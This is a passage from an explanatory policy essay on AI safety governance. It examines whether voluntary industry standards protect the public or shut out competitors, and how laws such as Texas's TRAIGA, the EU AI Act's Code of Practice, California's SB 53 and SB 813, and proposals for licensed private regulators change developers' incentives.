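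Supporters of shared rules can reply that a small company's model can be dangerous too. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that a voluntary safety code is only as good as its weakest link, so exempting small companies could leave the most important gap. If the evaluations in the example prevented 500 million dollars of harm a year, they would be worth having even if a competitor closed. Hassabis argues for relying on industry money because a testing body needs a lot of computing power and highly skilled staff.

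Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make him wrong about who should write the rules. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, so a demanding common standard would probably require Cohere to change more than most firms.

The two sides could agree on changes that keep the protection and reduce the burden. If both developers in the example went through the same evaluations but split the total bill of 40 million in proportion to revenue, the smaller one would pay about 0.8 million instead of 20 million. FINRA already charges its members partly by income. A rule could also apply only to models above a certain level of capability, which would spare companies that build on less powerful ones. If an industry body rejects such changes without a good safety reason, it becomes much more plausible that it wants to exclude competitors.

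### Telling a protective rule from an exclusionary one

The same rule can protect the public and exclude competitors, and the people who write it may sincerely believe that they care only about protecting the public. Examining how the rule works is therefore more useful than arguing about motives. Outsiders could check most of the following if an industry body published its rules, fees and decisions.

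| What to check | Suggests protection | Suggests exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | The measured abilities of a model | A developer's size, country or membership |
| What the founders had to change | They delayed, redesigned or dropped something | They already met every requirement |
| Access to tests | Outsiders wait no longer than members and pay in proportion to revenue | Outsiders wait longer or pay more |
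| Ways to comply | Any method that achieves the same result | Only the founders' own tools or methods |
| Going beyond the minimum | Members may do so and advertise it | Members agree not to |
| Refusals | Written reasons and an appeal to someone who isn't a competitor | No reasons, or competitors decide |
| What members tell each other | Test methods, flaws and incidents | Prices, customers or release plans |

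The second test can mislead if the founders were unusually careful from the start, like the clean firm in the pollution example. It is more informative alongside the fourth. If the founders already comply and also insist on their own tools, competitors have to pay to comply and gain little in return.

Waiting times matter a lot in a fast-moving industry. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a developer waited 40 days longer than its competitors for a certificate, the tasks rival models could handle would become about 26 percent longer during the extra wait. A body could cause such a delay by having too few testers, so a long wait isn't proof of bad intent, but the body should still publish its waiting times.

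US courts have applied a similar test to refusals. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas brokerages. The Supreme Court accepted that the exchange had a duty to police its members, but found it liable because it had given the brokerages' owner no notice, reasons or hearing. An AI body that refused a certificate in the same way would risk a similar lawsuit.

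The White House accord raises few of these concerns so far, because its signatories have mostly promised to control themselves. The Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create would raise more, because it would reportedly certify auditors. If large customers began to require an audit from an auditor it had certified, a small developer would depend on a body that its competitors had founded. The first things to check would be which auditors the Authority rejected and why, and how many certified auditors would accept a small developer as a client.

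## How law changes the incentive to adopt

Competition law limits what firms may agree on, but other laws can give each firm a reason to adopt a standard that remains voluntary. In the ten-firm example, adopting the safety standard left a firm 5 worse off. A legislature can offset that loss by giving adopters a defence in court or a legal presumption that they comply with a broader duty. It can also require each firm to publish a safety policy and follow it, or threaten stricter rules if too few firms act on their own.

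### A defence in court

A legal defence is worth the fines or damages it saves. Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance each year of facing a lawsuit that would cost it 80, and following the standard would let it defeat three-quarters of such lawsuits. Adopting then saves the firm 6 a year on average. If adopting would otherwise leave it at most 5 a year worse off, the firm adopts regardless of what its competitors do.

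The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* offers a defence of this kind. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper (2025). It bans a short list of uses, such as building an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review is protected if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI (a companion to the main framework) or a similar recognised framework. A company that finds the violation by testing, or hears about it from somebody else, gets the same protection without following any framework. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations*, describes the defence more broadly, as one for companies that comply with NIST's framework.

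The penalties are also small. A violation that can't be fixed costs between $80,000 and $200,000, and a continuing one up to $40,000 a day. A company that fixes the problem within 60 days of hearing from the attorney general, and documents the fix, pays nothing. If a company had a 2 percent chance each year of paying $200,000, a perfect defence would be worth $4,000 a year, too little to pay for much work on a risk framework.

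The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so if NIST revises the profile, the conditions for the Texas defence change without a vote in Texas.

Colorado went further, but replaced its law before it took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk-management programme in line with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and would have given companies that followed such a framework a defence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI has influenced a decision about them, and to offer a human review after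 a bad outcome. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it drops the risk-management programmes, the duty of reasonable care and the defences.

Many companies had probably spent money preparing for the old law, and they can't get that money back. A legal reward is worth less to a firm that expects the legislature to withdraw it.

Standards can also matter in court without any statute. Fryc explains that American judges often accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but not as conclusive evidence. Some companies that followed industry standards have still had to pay punitive damages, for example because they knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people. An industry also can't protect itself by agreeing to do very little. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held a tugboat company liable for losing barges in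 a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

### A presumption of compliance

A presumption of compliance helps a firm more than a defence does, because it moves the burden of proof to the other side. Suppose that when a regulator investigates a firm, the evidence clearly favours the firm in 30 percent of cases, clearly favours the regulator in 20 percent and is inconclusive in 50 percent. The firm loses 70 percent of cases if it has to prove compliance, but 20 percent if the regulator has to prove a violation. With a penalty of 10 million euros, the presumption saves the firm an average of 5 million euros per investigation.

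The European Union's AI Act presumes that a company meets a duty if it follows an official European standard covering that duty. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act allows developers to rely on a code of practice until such a standard exists. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires a safety framework much like those that frontier developers had already written.

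Signing the Code gives a developer some legal advantages, but not a full presumption of compliance. The European Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, while other developers must explain how they comply and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

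By August 2025, the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, so Meta must still comply despite refusing. Developers are therefore choosing between two ways of meeting the same duties. If following the Code would cost a developer 8 million euros, and its own method would cost 5 million plus 4 million in lawyers and paperwork to convince the Commission, signing would save it 1 million. A developer whose existing practices are further from the Code might save money by refusing. Because developers must meet the duties either way, signing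 is a much easier decision than adopting a safety standard when the alternative is to do nothing.

Some American states have considered presumptions too. Fryc describes a Washington bill that would presume a company complied if it followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* describes an Ohio bill that would presume a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed outside organisation had verified its system.

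### California's voluntary assessors

California considered a similar reward in SB 813, a bill on independent assessors. An earlier version might have protected certified developers in lawsuits, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*. The governor signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts already accept industry standards as evidence, so the law may add little to what a careful developer could have argued without it.

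The law doesn't require developers to hire an assessor. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but a state agency has until the start of 2028 to decide who qualifies as an assessor. A June 2026 version of the bill would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for audits, but the final law doesn't include it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists AI safety groups among the June version's supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents. A companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

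Under the final law, a developer may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This addresses one conflict of interest, though an assessor may still worry that a harsh report will lose it next year's contract. Randomly assigning auditors to factories removed this worry in the Gujarat experiment.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned frontier safety frameworks from a voluntary practice into a legal duty. It requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). As the Assembly committee summarises it, they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

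The state does not decide how strict a framework must be. For example, a developer must describe how it approaches national and international standards, but the law doesn't require it to adopt any. A developer could arguably comply by explaining why it doesn't follow ISO/IEC 42001.

By penalizing broken promises, the law gives customers and competitors more reason to believe a developer's promises. But it also makes an ambitious promise riskier than a vague one, and Stelling and colleagues had already found vague wording in most frameworks. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer could avoid any penalty by refusing to sign the agreement, whereas a developer in California has to publish something but can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less.

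Fines alone are unlikely to make a large company keep an expensive promise. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. If a delay required by its framework would cost a developer $50 million in sales, paying the fine would be much cheaper. Embarrassment and lawsuits may matter more, if somebody discovers the violation. The California Governor's Office (2025) notes that the law protects whistleblowers and lets companies and the public report safety incidents to the state. Employees, as well as outside auditors, could therefore expose a developer that secretly ignores its own framework.

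Under SB 53, a company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The law's definition of a frontier model may already be out of date. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the computing threshold, if he included the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law requires. The law also requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year, and the legislature could fix the problem by adopting them.

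New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but the legislature amended it to closely resemble California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that don't pose an immediate danger. Repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

### The threat of something stricter

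The threat of a law can also encourage firms to adopt a standard. Suppose legislators tell the ten firms that unless all of them adopt the safety standard, they may pass a law whose requirements would cost each firm 12. If the other nine adopt, the tenth gets 4 by joining them. If it refuses, it gets, on average, 9 minus 12 times the chance that the law passes. Joining is better if that chance is above about 42 percent.

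The threat of a law gives a firm less reason to adopt when few others have. If nobody else has adopted, one firm can't prevent the law by adopting, so it waits. And if legislators would settle for eight adopters out of ten firms, two can free ride on the rest.

A firm can also spend money on lobbying to make the law less likely. Suppose the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, and lobbying that costs 1 would reduce that to 30 percent. The firm would get 9 − 3.6 − 1 = 4.4 by lobbying and refusing the standard, compared with 4 by adopting it.

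The EU wrote a threat of this kind into the AI Act, which allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if developers and the other participants had not finished an adequate code of practice by 2 August 2025. The Code was due in May and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the August deadline. The threat may have helped, though the companies also needed to know how to comply with duties that were about to apply to them.

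In the United States, the threat of regulation comes from several bills in Congress, none of which has passed. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties.

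A developer that thought the MONITOR Act was likely to pass would have a strong reason to make the White House accord look successful. But the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer, and President Trump has favoured self-policing, so companies may not expect strict rules soon.

### Licensed regulators that compete for customers

All four methods leave most technical decisions to companies or private standards bodies. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the expertise to turn a goal such as "safe" into technical requirements, and that the private bodies that might do it don't answer to voters. Private engineers can reasonably decide how to stop a steam boiler from exploding, because everybody wants that. But ISO/IEC 42001 leaves political questions to each business, such as how much discrimination to tolerate in a hiring system.

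Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose a market in regulation. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the industry has to hire one of these regulators, which write the detailed rules, monitor their clients and may impose fines. The regulators compete on price and convenience, so each has a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

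For example, a private regulator might require a self-driving car company to share data from its vehicles, then analyse that data with machine learning to spot behaviour that tends to lead to accidents. A rival regulator might prefer tests on a closed track. The government would compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients without needing to judge the regulators' methods.

Hadfield and Clark also apply the idea to biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for ways around their protections. An expert group would license testing companies that could justify "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help people outside governments make such weapons. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and tighten or clarify the requirement as it learned more.

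Hiring a regulator is compulsory in this scheme, so a company can't free ride by staying out. Only the choice of regulator is voluntary.

### Why competing regulators might be lenient

If companies choose their own regulator, they may choose the least demanding one. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators should not be able to compete on quality, because each has to achieve government-set outcomes to keep its licence.

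This works only if the government is likely enough to notice leniency. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra million dollars a year by being lenient with its clients, and its licence is worth 20 million dollars in future profits. The regulator profits from leniency unless the government has at least a 5 percent chance each year of detecting it and revoking the licence.

As safeguards, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government evaluate each regulator before licensing it, then audit samples of its clients' work or try to break through its protections. The government could attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. It might also limit each regulator's share of the market. If one regulator supervised 80 percent of an industry, the government might not dare to close it, because that would leave most companies without a legal supervisor.

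They also want companies to be able to switch regulators fairly easily, so that a company isn't stranded if its regulator is closed. But easy switching also helps a company leave a regulator it finds too strict. Requiring companies to explain each switch to the government might reduce this problem, though they don't propose this.

For decades, developers in England could choose either the local council or a private inspector to check that a building met the regulations. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, the official inquiry concluded that private inspectors' interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition with them gave councils a similar conflict. Council staff had inspected Grenfell Tower, so public inspection did not by itself protect residents.

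Outcomes are much easier to measure for car accidents than for catastrophes. A testing company might approve dangerous models for ten years without an attack happening, so the government would have to judge the company's tests instead. Judging tests requires much of the technical expertise that governments supposedly lack, although evaluating a few testing companies probably takes fewer experts than writing detailed rules for every AI system. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) adds that standards based on outcomes can be hard to audit and open to gaming.

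Regulatory markets look most promising for frequent, measurable harms. For rare disasters, the safeguards depend heavily on the government being able to spot a weak test before anything goes wrong.

### Does voluntary action delay law?

Supporters hope voluntary standards will show lawmakers what works, while critics think they give lawmakers an excuse to wait. Schiff writes that companies have raced to set up their own rules partly to forestall heavy-handed ones. Hadfield and Freedman argue that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by making companies appear accountable.

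Some voluntary practices have become law since 2023. Frontier safety frameworks began as company policies in 2023, and by January 2026 California required them. Gupta observes that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI referred to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content labelling, both of which companies had popularised. The EU's AI Act encourages developers of open-source tools to use model cards.

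Companies' positions can also change as they gain experience. In 2024 Anthropic argued that governments and companies should try independent testing before deciding what the law should require. According to the California Assembly committee, Anthropic was calling for mandatory testing by June 2026, and Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that failed.

The critics can point to as many retreats. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, the commission was dropped from SB 813, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also notes that EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the AI Act.

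But these retreats are weak evidence that voluntary standards caused the delay. Goodwin attributes Colorado's change to worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Nobody seems to have argued that self-regulation by Colorado's employers made a law unnecessary. Self-regulation has not made the public complacent either. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac poll of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

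The critics are more persuasive about what the laws contain. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models, and would have let the state sue them if their models caused serious harm. Most large AI companies that took a position opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, mostly required what the leading developers already did. A law like that adds little to their burden, but it prevents them from abandoning those practices altogether. It also applies to developers that had done less.

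Voluntary standards seem to have affected the content of laws more than their timing. They gave legislators a text that companies could hardly call impossible to follow, but they may also have led legislators to think that text was sufficient. We can't know whether legislators would have passed stricter laws, or none at all, without the voluntary commitments of 2023.

Hadfield and Freedman's historical examples suggest that the answer also depends on the kind of standard. Time zones solved a coordination problem, and American railways agreed on them among themselves because each gained from using the same clock as the others. Stock exchanges also made their own rules, but investors needed protection from the exchanges' own members, and after the crash of 1929 Congress put the exchanges under the supervision of the SEC.

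### Developers beyond the law's reach

A government can easily punish a company that has offices, staff and customers in its territory. The Texas law applies to anyone whose AI product Texans use, and the EU law applies to foreign developers that offer a model in Europe. But a developer with no assets in either place can ignore a fine, and shutting it out of the market may be the most a government can do.

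Even that penalty hardly affects an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. After publication, the developer can't recall the copies, and users can remove many of the model's safeguards. A government can still punish a local company that uses the model illegally, or require websites to stop hosting it, but neither measure will stop a criminal who already has a copy.

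How much a safety law helps when some models are unregulated depends on how far those models lag behind. Suppose a law makes the leading developers add strong protections against biological misuse, and an unprotected model with the same abilities appears nine months later. The law has delayed the danger by nine months, which governments could use to improve vaccines and disease monitoring. If the gap is two weeks, the law has achieved almost nothing against this danger, although it may still prevent harms from the regulated products themselves.

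The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Gupta reports that experts have criticised the Act's definition of an open-source licence as unclear.

Foreign developers often face rules in their own countries. Hadfield and Clark argue that China does regulate AI, and describe a 2024 standard that requires developers to compile at least 500 test questions that a chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. This is more precise than anything in SB 53, but many of China's rules are meant to protect the state's control over public debate, and such a test doesn't show whether a model would help someone outside China make a weapon.

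### When one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global markets the "Brussels effect". A company that sells worldwide may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere if maintaining separate versions is expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 million euros a year in Europe alone and 20 million worldwide, and maintaining a separate European version costs another 15 million. Using the safeguard everywhere then costs 20 million, while using it only in Europe costs 25 million, so customers outside Europe get it too.

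A law's effect outside its own jurisdiction is probably strongest when it leads developers to change the model itself. If a European rule leads a developer to test a model for biological dangers before release and fix what it finds, users of the same model in Brazil and India also benefit. Developers can easily limit other measures to one region, such as a notice telling people that they are talking to an AI. Developers can also leave a market. In 2024 Meta excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images, citing unpredictable European regulation.

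Rules also spread when legislators copy them. New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, and Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska that copy or expand on it. Similar rules benefit companies, which can write one framework for every state. But legislators can copy mistakes too, such as a computing threshold that misses capable models.

The retreat from strict rules can spread too. Fryc describes several bills modelled on Colorado's original law, which Colorado has now abandoned. xAI has challenged that law in court, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon warn that the Justice Department may sue over the replacement under an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. Because the federal government is threatening to override state laws, firms can rely less on any state's promise of a legal reward.

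International agreement on a single set of rules is usually slow. Hadfield and Clark cite an attempt to harmonise rules for medical devices that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. They propose instead that countries license the same private regulators while setting their own goals. In their example, seven regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one uses jury-like panels.

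One country accepts all seven regulators. A second rejects those that use panels, and a third rejects those that audit training data. A company that hires a regulator that uses statistical tests can then sell in all three countries, although it may have to meet a different numerical target in each. The countries don't have to agree on what fairness means, but each has to trust a regulator paid by foreign companies to enforce that country's definition.
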